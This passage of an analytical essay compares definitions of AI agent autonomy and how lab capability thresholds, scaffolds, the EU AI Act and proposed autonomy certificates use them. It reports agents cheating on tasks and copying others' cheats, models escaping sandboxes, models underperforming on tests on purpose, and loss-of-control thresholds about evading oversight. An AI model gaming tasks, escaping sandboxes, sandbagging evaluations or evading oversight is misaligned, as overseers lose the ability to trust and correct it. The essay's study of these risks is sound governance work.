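One of Vaid's experiments resembles case 5, in which a second model reviews the agents' work. The experiment shows that blocking a bad action does not necessarily stop other agents from learning from it. The reviewing model approved only one of 172 cheats. Then 172 agents saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", and 59 of them cheated too.

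Someone inspecting the code would notice the shared record, because it is part of the scaffold. But the record is empty before release, and whether it later contains a cheat depends on what the agents do.

Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that successive Claude models also differed in how well they respected the same sandbox limits, and that Mythos 5.2 escaped fewer times in Anthropic's controlled tests.

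It is less clear that these are differences in autonomy. No person approved the steps of Vaid's agents in any of the experiments, and the agents' freedom stayed the same while their obedience to the rules changed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that how much autonomy a system has is distinct from how reliably it uses it. If so, the experiments strongly support testing behaviour but give little reason to define autonomy by it.

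The experiments also cast doubt on the premise that evaluators can sample behaviour well enough. An evaluator who tested the agents one at a time would have correctly reported that 7% cheated but missed what happens in teams. The choice of problem mattered too. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, 30% of agents were cheating after three rounds if the honest agents posted no warnings. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

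Data from everyday use have other gaps. Anthropic sampled individual tool calls from its public interface, so an agent that edits files hundreds of times counts for much more than one that sends a single email. Anthropic also could not tell whether some actions, such as financial trades, were real or simulated. Sampling is even harder when actions are rare or when models suspect a test. Evaluators can learn a lot about common actions under conditions similar to those they tested, but they can't establish that an agent will never do something.

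### The role-based argument

The role-based argument is that the people around a system need to know which decisions are theirs, that designers determine this when they build the product, and that people then take the role the design gives them. If so, people can learn from the level what they are supposed to do, and the level stays accurate when only the model changes.

The weakest premise is that people perform the role a level assigns them. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem, and Anthropic has since published data on it. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused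 it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published the results to justify replacing the prompts, and the testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects. But even if people caught dangerous commands three times as often in their own work, they would still approve more than half of them.

Case 2, the loop with approval, is at L1 whether or not its user reads the prompts, because the level describes the user's role as designed. Usage data that only count approvals also do not distinguish careful approvals from careless ones.

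People seem to pay more attention to plans than to permission requests. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of these rejections may reflect taste rather than concern about safety, but they suggest that many users read the plans. This supports ranking roles by what people approve rather than how often they approve.

A second hard case is a model that acts as the approver. In the same study, Anthropic's reviewing model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 of the 910 that the testers approved. When levels are defined by role, an agent with this reviewer and no human involvement is at L5, while an agent whose user approves every command is at L1. The L5 agent could therefore have much better protection against dangerous commands than the L1 agent.

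Feng and colleagues count only whoever made the initial request as the user, so the level can also depend on which model approves a sub-agent's commands. The sub-agent could be at L5 if a separate reviewer approves them but at L1 if the orchestrator does, because only the orchestrator's approvals count as user involvement. Counting only human involvement would remove this inconsistency. The level would then show how much a person is involved, but not how well the system prevents harmful actions.

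### Behavioural and constitutive autonomy

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", so one could object that none of these agents is autonomous, since people give them their goals and rules. Researchers in artificial life, a field that tries to create systems with properties of living things, faced a similar problem long before language model agents existed. In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) found no agreed definition and divided the existing ones into two groups.

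Behavioural autonomy is the capacity to interact stably or flexibly with an environment. A robot can have it even if a designer decided what the robot is and what it is for. Constitutive autonomy requires a system to produce and maintain itself as a distinct thing, as a living cell does by continually rebuilding its own parts.

Behavioural autonomy is so broad that some definitions include thermostats. Constitutive autonomy is more precise, but it excludes nearly everything except living organisms. Froese and colleagues therefore treat the two as separate dimensions. They concluded that artificial agents had gained behavioural autonomy, but that most research had not addressed constitutive autonomy.

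This distinction answers the objection about goals and rules. None of the five cases is constitutively autonomous, because people build the scaffold and keep it running, but the cases can still differ in behavioural autonomy. Cihon and colleagues cite the distinction and choose a form of behavioural autonomy for their work, the ability to carry out decisions without human oversight.

All three definitions, including the structural one, concern behavioural autonomy in this broad sense, so the distinction does not settle which to use. An agent's code shows how its parts fit together, but that does not mean the agent produces and maintains them. The disagreement over the nightly pipeline has a precedent. Froese and colleagues quote two researchers who argued that a robot is hardly autonomous if the experimenter has largely dictated its behaviour.

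### Reporting three measures separately

A developer could avoid choosing a definition by separately reporting what an agent's settings permit, what it can finish unaided, and what it does in use. Researchers have proposed similar divisions. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses two five-level scales, one for the user's role and one for the reach of the agent's actions. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats autonomy as dependent on factors including self-directedness, self-sufficiency and the setting in which people use the system.

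*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for use inside a company, in this case ExxonMobil. Each agent gets a capability level from C1 to C5, which limits the autonomy level the company may allow it, from A1 to A5. An agent at C3, for example, can get at most A3. The company then considers the risks and chooses a level within that limit.

At A3, a person supervises the agent, and any action the agent takes without approval must be reversible or come with a way to limit the damage. At A4, people set the goal and constraints but don't approve individual actions. Zheng and colleagues consider a coding agent's changes to a repository reversible, unlike commands that control a chemical process.

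Suppose the failing-test agent is at C3 with Model A and at C4 with Model B. Switching to Model B raises the highest permissible level from A3 to A4, but the agent stays at A3 until somebody decides to give it more freedom. This handles an upgrade better than any of the three definitions alone, because the company can see that the agent has become more capable without automatically permitting it to do more.

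However, a limit on what a company should allow doesn't describe what companies actually allow. The nightly pipeline merges code with nobody present, although its model does no planning. A report on existing systems should be able to show when an agent has more permission than its capability justifies, because this is a warning sign.

Zheng and colleagues also leave out how the agent behaves in use. Anthropic considers both capability tests and usage data incomplete on their own, and the study of permission prompts shows why a company needs to know more than the settings. Two customers could run the same loop with approval, but one might read every command and the other none. To tell them apart, a company would have to plant dangerous commands or test supervision some other way.

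Task complexity is an alternative to time horizons for measuring what an agent can finish unaided. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) groups tasks by complexity, calculates the agent's success rate in each group, and finds the most complex group that the agent can complete reliably without help. It calls the result autonomy, although the result is a measure of capability. Lassiter and Bent point out that most evaluations of autonomy likewise rely on capability benchmarks.

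Reporting the three measures separately resolves most of the conflicts in the five cases. Turning off the approval prompts between cases 2 and 3 changes what the settings permit, while installing Model B between cases 3 and 4 changes what the agent can finish. The nightly pipeline can have broad permission to run alone and still be unable to handle unusual faults.

Using three measures means giving up a single level, which seems right because any total would depend on somebody's choice of weights, as with the five structural attributes. But three measures are harder to fit on a label, and a developer could advertise whichever one looks best, such as a long horizon to customers and strict default permissions to a regulator. A rule for agents "above level 3" would also have to specify which measure it used.

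A company can still combine the measures into one level for a particular decision, as Zheng and colleagues do when they set an agent's allowed autonomy. This works because the company knows what job the agent will have and what harm a mistake could cause. A laboratory that releases a model to the public doesn't know this about every agent its customers will build.

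## Which definition laboratory capability thresholds need

A laboratory has to judge a model's dangers before customers build agents around it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do this with capability thresholds, levels of capability at which a laboratory's policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. These policies are voluntary, although laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Autonomy matters in thresholds for AI that does AI research and in those for loss of control, where a model undermines the people meant to be in charge of it.

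### Thresholds for AI research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, describes two ways to cross its research threshold. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if AI capabilities start improving at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The new rate must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without such help.

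Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one year. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold, so doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth in a year (9²), not 18-fold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it fully automates AI research. The evidence for that could be a superhuman research agent, or a sustained speedup, over several months, in which a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024.

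Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also has two levels. The lower one applies once people have used a model to make AI progress substantially faster than it was historically. The higher one applies if a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost.

All three policies therefore combine evidence of what a model could do with evidence of what is happening to research. The second kind of evidence describes a whole company, including its staff, computers and many agents, so it may not point to any particular model. Zinner (2026) gives an example in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the company's research threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The next day, Anthropic announced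 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Evidence about the pace of research can also fail to reveal a very capable model. In July, Anthropic decided that the acceleration test would not be met if AI dramatically sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress constant. The company wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admits has been hard to define. OpenAI's alternative, a superhuman research agent, is no easier to apply. A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally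 flawed*, argues that OpenAI never defines such an agent, and that self-improvement was the only tracked risk without an outside evaluator when OpenAI assessed GPT-5.5.

### Thresholds for loss of control

For loss of control, Anthropic asks whether an AI system could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The system needs only a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge, but people must also rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could therefore meet the threshold inside a laboratory, where it helps train and test its successors, but not in a homework app.

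Google DeepMind has a "tracked" level, set lower than its critical levels, for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it if it understands its deployment and can evade basic oversight so well that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control without further safeguards.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold of this kind. It lists long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards as research categories, which are risks OpenAI wants to understand better before setting thresholds. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, includes loss of control among its risk tiers.

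Autonomy was once more prominent in all three policies. Anthropic's first version had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to keep itself running and spread without people. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this into a checkpoint that prompted more testing, because it no longer thought those abilities, at the level it had set, justified stronger safeguards. Its current list of thresholds leaves it out. OpenAI tracked "Model Autonomy" until April 2025, when it split the category into self-improvement, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication. Google DeepMind (2024) had a separate "Autonomy" domain. Version 3.1 has no such domain and merges misalignment with AI research, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 treated as separate risks.

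Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still uses "autonomy" as a label, discussing misalignment under the heading "Autonomy threat model 1". But dropping the word from the thresholds makes sense, because doing research unaided, copying oneself and evading oversight are different abilities that need different tests.

### What the laboratories test

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
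| **What it tests** | Released models, and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks | Frontier models and agents, in the best available scaffolds | Frontier models, in scaffolds like those people will probably build |
| **Elicitation** | No specific standard | Strongest settings, almost no refusals, and fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights | "Appropriate" scaffolding, computing power and other aids |
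| **What triggers a new assessment** | Three to six months passing, or a significantly more capable or risky model | A new frontier model, a much stronger agent, or a significant change in deployment | A first external release, or a later version with material gains |
| **What follows from the research threshold** | Security projects, logging of AI development, alignment tests and public reports | High: stronger security. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |

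None of the three laboratories limits its tests to the product a customer buys. OpenAI comes closest to testing products, because its policy covers agents as well as models, including important agents that only its own staff use. It is also the most explicit about elicitation, meaning evaluators' efforts to bring out a model's full capability. It tries to match what a determined attacker could achieve, and regards any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

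Anthropic has moved away from fixed rules. Its first policy specified 1% of computing power for elicitation and a sixfold safety buffer. The second called for evaluators to match the effort they expected from attackers, and required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of improvements made after training. Version 3.4 of the policy has none of these rules, although regular risk reports still cover every released model.

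Rules did not guarantee good elicitation. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. Still, Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts seven developers whose policies address elicitation and nine whose policies address how often to test.

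Google's triggers apply to new models and new versions, and Google usually checks for material gains after it finishes another round of training. A better scaffold around an unchanged model would not trigger a check, so Google would have to discover the change through monitoring, outside evaluations or its own extra tests.

### What happens after a crossing

The consequences of reaching a threshold differ more than the thresholds do. GovAI recalls that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now promises a delay only in certain situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor that will soon have one has strong safety measures, Anthropic will wait until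 its own are at least as good. It reasons that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones could set the pace.

Crossing the research threshold therefore doesn't by itself require Anthropic to pause, but the company can still choose to. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November the company's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development.

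OpenAI's rule is stricter as written, since OpenAI must stop further development when a model reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. The rule's first test came in cybersecurity. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework after its model Astra came close to the Critical level. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level and described stronger safeguards for the release.

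Google can continue developing a model after it crosses a capability threshold, but an internal body must find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases the model or uses it for something like automating AI research. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises this reliance on internal judgement. Anthropic requires an outside review if a risk report covers a model over the research threshold and the report's public version omits important information.

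### The best scaffold rather than the shipped one

Most of these policies treat capability as something a model has, yet evaluators can only observe a model in some scaffold. Let *h*(*m*, *s*) be the performance of model *m* in scaffold *s*, and let *S* be the set of scaffolds that someone could plausibly build. The model's capability is then its best performance in any of them:

*H*(*m*) = max *h*(*m*, *s*), taken over every *s* in *S*.

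If the line is at *L*, the model crosses it when *H*(*m*) ≥ *L*. A product has only one scaffold, *p*, and as long as *p* belongs to *S*, the product's performance *h*(*m*, *p*) is at most *H*(*m*). So if the product reaches the line, its model has crossed it, but the model may have crossed it even if the product falls below.

Thresholds for misuse should use the maximum because the attacker chooses the scaffold. When OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level, it judged what the model could do "with the right tools and access" rather than what it did in ChatGPT.

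Suppose a laboratory draws a line at a 50% time horizon of four hours. Evaluators could put Model A in three scaffolds.

| Scaffold | Time horizon | Reaches the four-hour line? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop, as in case 3 | 1 hour | No |
| The company's product, which also runs tests after every edit | 3 hours | No |
| Orchestrator that makes several attempts and checks them | 6 hours | Yes |

The product is below the threshold, but Model A is above it because *H*(*A*) is six hours. The laboratory should therefore apply the required safeguards even if it never intends to sell the third scaffold, because customers who can send requests directly to the model could build that scaffold themselves.

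Cases 1, 2 and 3 all use Model A, which exceeds the threshold. The nightly pipeline's fixed script and the second case's approval prompts don't change this, because someone who wanted to misuse Model A would use neither. Structural and role-based definitions describe only the scaffold a developer chose, so a misuse threshold needs a behavioural definition. That definition has to be based on tests, because usage data would reflect only the scaffolds people happened to use. Such a threshold measures capability, even where its wording refers to autonomy.

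The argument works less well for loss of control. No attacker chooses the scaffold in that case, so the danger depends on which systems people run, what those systems can access and how much people rely on them. Anthropic is right to include reliance and access in that threshold. But the scaffolds in use don't set a firm limit on what an agent can do, because an agent that can run code and send requests to its own model could build itself a better scaffold.

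### How much a better scaffold adds

Letting an agent make several attempts is one of the simplest improvements, and the time horizon curve shows how much it could add in theory. If Model A has a one-hour horizon and β is 1, its chance of success on a task that takes a person 5.3 hours is about 16%. The chance that at least one of four independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.16)⁴ ≈ 50%.

A scaffold that ran four attempts and always selected a correct one if there was one would raise the horizon from one hour to 5.3 hours, with no change to the model.

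Real gains are smaller because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. GPT-5's average success rate on METR's tasks near its horizon was about 50%. If six attempts were independent, at least one would succeed on 98% of such tasks. But GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of them, so repeated attempts, even with a perfect checker, would have raised its success rate only to about 67%. Scaffolds that give the model better tools or information might also help with the tasks where it always failed.

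*OmniCode* and *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* compare whole scaffolds, but their comparisons are less useful here because neither paper gives a time horizon for each scaffold. A laboratory would need those time horizons to decide how far below the threshold a test result should be.

Scaffolds probably matter even more for AI research than for single coding tasks. Google DeepMind expects faster research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It cites this as a reason against the most costly security at its lower research level, because a thief who stole only the model would not get the rest of the system.

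### Where the set of scaffolds ends

The weakest part of the argument is the set *S*, which has no natural boundary. If a scaffold included a finished program for attacking a power station, even a very weak model could launch the attack by calling it. The maximum would then be high for every model and would not measure any model's own ability. Evaluators could address this by running a weak model in the same scaffold and crediting the stronger model only with the difference. OpenAI does something similar for biological weapons, counting only help beyond what 2021 tools could provide.

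Cost can also limit the set. An agent that could replace a researcher for a billion dollars a day would not speed up research, so Anthropic's factor of five and Google's requirement of comparable cost are important parts of their definitions. For misuse, the limit should be the attacker's budget, which could range from a student's savings to a government's funds.

The right definition also depends on people's access to the model. Someone using only an app can change a few settings, a developer who can send requests to the model can write a new scaffold, and someone who has the model's weights can also retrain it. OpenAI adjusts its elicitation to the access it plans to give. But a laboratory's own engineers have full access before any release, so a threshold for internal use needs to cover the widest set of changes.

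The set also grows over time. If nothing is removed from *S*, *H*(*m*) can rise but cannot fall. Suppose a programmer publishes the third scaffold in the example six months after Model A's release. Model A crosses the threshold that day, although the laboratory has changed nothing. A laboratory that runs the model on its own servers could add safeguards or restrict access, but it can't take back weights it has already published.

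Even with a well-defined set, evaluators can try only a few scaffolds. If they tested just the first two in the example, they would report three hours and clear Model A by mistake. They could multiply their best result by a safety factor to allow for untested scaffolds. With a factor of 1.2, they would get 3.6 hours and still clear the model, but with a factor of 1.5 they would get 4.5 hours and not clear it. The right factor depends on how much better the untested scaffolds might be, which the evaluators don't know. Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer partly because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

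Trying many scaffolds creates the opposite error, because one may score above the threshold by luck. If the true ability of an agent were below the threshold with all ten scaffolds, and each had an independent 10% chance of scoring above it, at least one would do so about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Evaluators can correct for this by retesting the best scaffold on new tasks. They could also publish how the best score changed as they spent more effort. If it was still rising when they stopped, they probably had not found the maximum.

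A model might also do badly on a test on purpose. OpenAI proposes either using elicitation that overcomes this or assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model could have scored. The upper bound is safer if evaluators can't tell whether a low score is deliberate, though it could hold back models that are simply weak.

For AI research, Google DeepMind can address much of this uncertainty by using its own progress as evidence of how close a model is to the threshold. Attackers may work harder than evaluators to bring out a model's ability to write malware, but Google doesn't expect anyone to work harder than Google at using its models for AI research. This evidence is convincing while a model stays inside the company, but less so once rival laboratories can use it. It also gives little warning, because a company can observe faster progress only after it has begun.

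### The agent that needs one approval

Feng and colleagues object to thresholds that depend on whether an agent works without human involvement. An agent that needs one simple approval may be as risky as an agent that needs none, but only the second would meet such a threshold. The objection applies to OpenAI's Critical thresholds for biology and cybersecurity, because both include work that a model completes "without human intervention".

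Taking the maximum over scaffolds answers part of it. If a person only has to click "yes", anybody can write a scaffold that clicks "yes" automatically, and that scaffold belongs to *S*, so the approval has no effect on *H*(*m*). Evaluators can check whether the agent needs the person by substituting a script that approves everything and seeing if the agent does just as well.

If the agent does worse, the person was helping, for example by supplying a password or rejecting a bad plan. Feng and colleagues' objection still applies in this case, because an attacker could often provide the same help. A model that can break into a hospital's computers after ten minutes of unskilled assistance is hardly safer than one that needs none. A laboratory could account for this by including scaffolds with a limited amount of human help in *S* and stating how much time and skill it assumes. Feng and colleagues'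 assisted evaluation would be a good way to measure how close a model is to the threshold, since it finds the least help an agent needs to succeed.

For loss of control, the person who approves an action is trying to prevent harm, so requiring approval could reduce the risk. But most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. A laboratory that counted a single approval as a major safeguard would need evidence that its own staff reject such commands much more often.

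### What structural facts can still do

Structural facts can show when an old test result no longer applies, although they can't show that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI already requires a new assessment if a significant new feature, access to fine-tuning or the release of weights makes its earlier reports out of date. Other useful triggers would be a new kind of tool, longer memory, the ability to start sub-agents, or much higher limits on time and spending. Evaluators can detect all of these by inspecting the scaffold.

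Turning off the approval prompts between cases 2 and 3 doesn't change Model A's capability, so a misuse threshold needs no new test. A loss-of-control threshold might need one, because nobody would be reviewing the agent's actions any more. Case 4 replaces Model A with Model B, which the laboratory should assess if it hasn't already. Case 5 adds sub-agents, so evaluators should test Model B again unless they have already tested it with a good orchestrator.

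How a laboratory uses a model can also trigger a reporting requirement. Anthropic must include an internal model in its risk reports if it uses the model for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This rule depends on how much freedom Anthropic gives the model, so it applies even if the model's test scores have not changed.

Permissions and sandboxes matter again once a model has crossed a capability threshold. One argument OpenAI accepts for the safety of a misaligned model is that the system's design gives it no way to cause the harm. In the example, a laboratory could use this argument for a copy of Model A that runs only inside the nightly pipeline, with credentials that don't let it merge anything. The argument would not cover access that lets customers send requests directly to Model A and build their own scaffolds.

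## Which definition laws and deployment rules need

A company that deploys an agent runs one scaffold with known permissions and staff, so rules for deployed systems can take these into account. Capability thresholds cannot, because a laboratory has to allow for every scaffold that someone could build around its model. Several laws and official frameworks already refer to levels of autonomy, but the most detailed of them, the European Union's AI Act, provides no scale for assigning a level.

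### Three uses of autonomy in the AI Act

The Act first uses autonomy to define what it covers. An AI system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its input how to generate outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) define autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and the capability to operate without human intervention. This condition excludes only systems that run entirely under manual control. A system that needs a person to type every input still meets the condition if it produces the output by itself.

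Any autonomy above zero is therefore enough, and all five test cases qualify. Even case 2, the loop with approval, qualifies, because the user approves each command but doesn't write it. A code formatter that follows fixed rules written by people falls outside the Act because it infers nothing.

The EU AI Act's wording mixes two kinds of definition. "Designed to operate" refers to the part that designers leave to people, while "capabilities to operate without human intervention" refers to behaviour. The European Commission's guidelines say that the phrase concerns the system's ability to interact with its environment, not the choice of technique or model architecture, which counts against a structural reading. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Act requires so little autonomy that the choice of definition would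 rarely change whether a system qualifies.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires human oversight of high-risk systems that is "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Overseers must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, override it, and stop it "in a safe state". The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 doesn't explain how to determine the level of autonomy, but its list of what overseers must be able to do is closest to a role-based definition.

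The third use concerns general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are powerful enough that their makers have extra duties. Annex XIII of the Act, in the text published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists criteria for identifying these models, including the number of parameters, the computing power used in training and the number of business users. It lists autonomy under benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, so the test for autonomy is behavioural.

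The same criterion includes "the tools it has access to". But a model has no fixed set of tools. Model A has one command line tool in case 2 and could have 30 in another scaffold. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a comparison of eleven official and industry texts, finds that legal definitions consistently confuse what a model can do with how developers build an agent around it. Annex XIII seems to do the same. The criterion still makes sense if the Commission considers the tools that somebody could plausibly attach, as it would when applying a misuse threshold.

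### What applies to agents now

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them. The Act's rules take effect in stages.

| Date | Rules | What they mean for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first prohibitions | It must not harmfully manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities |
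| 2 August 2026 | Transparency | It must tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems in listed areas of use | Article 14 applies |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems in regulated products | Article 14 applies |

The duties of general-purpose model providers also already apply. Providers of models with systemic risk must consider autonomous capabilities and use in agents when they manage risks. The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing AI Act rules on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

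The last two dates come from an amending regulation that took effect in July, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation also exempts high-risk systems already in use before those dates, unless their design changes significantly afterward. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Case 4 differs from case 3 only in its model, so whether the exemption covered it would depend largely on whether replacing a model counts as a significant change in design.

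Guidance on agents is still limited. The Commission calls its views "only preliminary". In April, the EU's technology commissioner said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). The Commission's final transparency guidelines do mention agents, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph in its *Human oversight guideline*.

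### Definitions outside the EU

The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (February 2026) collects existing definitions of AI agents and agentic AI, and compares their features with the OECD's definition of an AI system. Most of the definitions describe an agent as producing outputs to achieve objectives "with a certain degree of autonomy". That wording doesn't specify how much autonomy a system needs to count as an agent, or how to measure it.

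Singapore launched a framework for agentic AI in January 2026 and issued version 1.5 in May (IMDA, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). The law firm Mayer Brown (2026), in its advice on following the framework, tells developers to assess risk by considering an agent's level of autonomy together with its access to sensitive data, the scope and reversibility of its actions, the complexity of its task, and the field's tolerance for error. Because autonomy is only one of these factors, a low autonomy rating would not make an agent with access to medical records safe.

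The US standards institute's 2005 guidance on unmanned systems uses a behavioural test of full autonomy, which is whether a system can accomplish its mission unaided. Cihon and colleagues treat the guidance as potentially applicable beyond robots.

| Text | What autonomy is used for | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3 | Deciding whether something is an AI system | Part role-based, part behavioural |
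| AI Act, Article 14 | Adjusting human oversight | Open, but closest to role-based |
| AI Act, Annex XIII | Identifying models with systemic risk | Behavioural |
| OECD paper | Describing agents | Open |
| Singapore's framework | Assessing risk | Open, one factor among several |
| US guidance of 2005 | Describing unmanned systems | Behavioural, within a defined scope |

### Three of the cases under Article 14

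Whether Article 14 applies depends on a system's purpose. An agent that repairs an online shop's software is very unlikely to be high-risk, however autonomous it is. Suppose instead that the failing test is in the control software of a water network, and that the agent counts as high-risk.

In case 2, a person can refuse every command, so the provider easily meets the duty to allow overrides. The duty to make monitoring possible is harder to meet, because prompts that cover one command at a time can hide a larger decision, such as replacing the date-handling library. A provider that relied on those prompts would need to add something like a summary of the plan and an alert when the agent departs from it.

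Case 3, the loop without approval, needs more of these measures because the agent acts without waiting for a person. The provider could supply a readable log, warnings about unusual actions and a way to interrupt the run. A stop button that left a database migration half finished would not meet the requirement for a safe halt.

In case 5, the orchestrator with a reviewing model, no person takes part. The reviewing model can't provide the oversight that Article 14 requires, because that must come from "natural persons". But the article says that people *can* effectively oversee the system while it is in use, so somebody may not have to watch every run. An on-call engineer who receives alerts and can stop the agent safely might be enough. A court could decide otherwise, and a numbered level would not settle the question.

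### How an autonomy certificate would work

Feng and colleagues propose a more exact instrument, the autonomy certificate. This is a digital document that sets the highest level at which an agent may operate, using their five levels, from L1, where the user is an operator, to L5, where the user only observes. It would work as follows:

1. **Application.** The developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent, deployed privately for testing, and an autonomy case. The case is modelled on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a stated setting. It sets out objectives, arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher.
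2. **Testing.** The outside body runs its own private evaluations to see whether the agent meets those objectives.
3. **Decision.** If it does, the body issues a certificate for that level. If not, the developer can revise the agent or the case and apply again.
4. **Use.** The certificate is valid only for a stated model, set of prompts, set of tools and environment. It travels with the agent's metadata, so that developers and other agents can read it.
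5. **Renewal.** A change to any of these specifications can invalidate the certificate, and the developer has to go through the procedure again. Minor changes could get a faster review.

For example, adding a tool that can modify a database would require renewal, because it creates new situations in which the agent might need approval. Moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard would also require renewal.

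For case 2, the outside body could grant L1 mostly by checking that the scaffold never runs a command without approval. Case 3 is harder because its developer might claim L4, where the user approves consequential actions, but the agent merges code without asking, so the body could reasonably refuse. Case 5 would get L5, which places no limit on the agent because there is no higher level, so a certificate would constrain the agent only if a rule attached conditions to L5.

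These examples suggest that some certificates would last longer than others. The L1 certificate for case 2 depends on the scaffold, which would enforce the approvals with Model B as it does with Model A. An L3 certificate depends on the agent consulting its user about the right things, and a new model might stop doing so. A sensible renewal rule would therefore require full retesting after a model change only if the claimed level depends on the model's behaviour.

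### Who could issue certificates, and how often

Feng and colleagues suggest three kinds of certificate issuer: government agencies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as METR, and companies. They compare the companies to Cloudflare, which issues security certificates to websites that meet basic configuration requirements. This comparison is too optimistic for most levels, because finding out when an agent consults its user takes many runs, while software can check a website's configuration in moments. A company would also have an incentive to be lenient, since developers could switch to another issuer.

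The EU's product safety system offers a more developed model. Governments designate independent organisations, called notified bodies, to check whether certain products meet legal requirements. Under the July amendments, where the law requires an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for these checks on some high-risk systems. These include many systems whose maker also built the underlying model. The Commission delegates the checks to notified bodies, which the provider pays. It can withdraw the delegation if a body does the job badly, which would give a certifier a reason not to be lenient. However, these bodies check compliance with the Act, and they would need new expertise to assign levels of autonomy.

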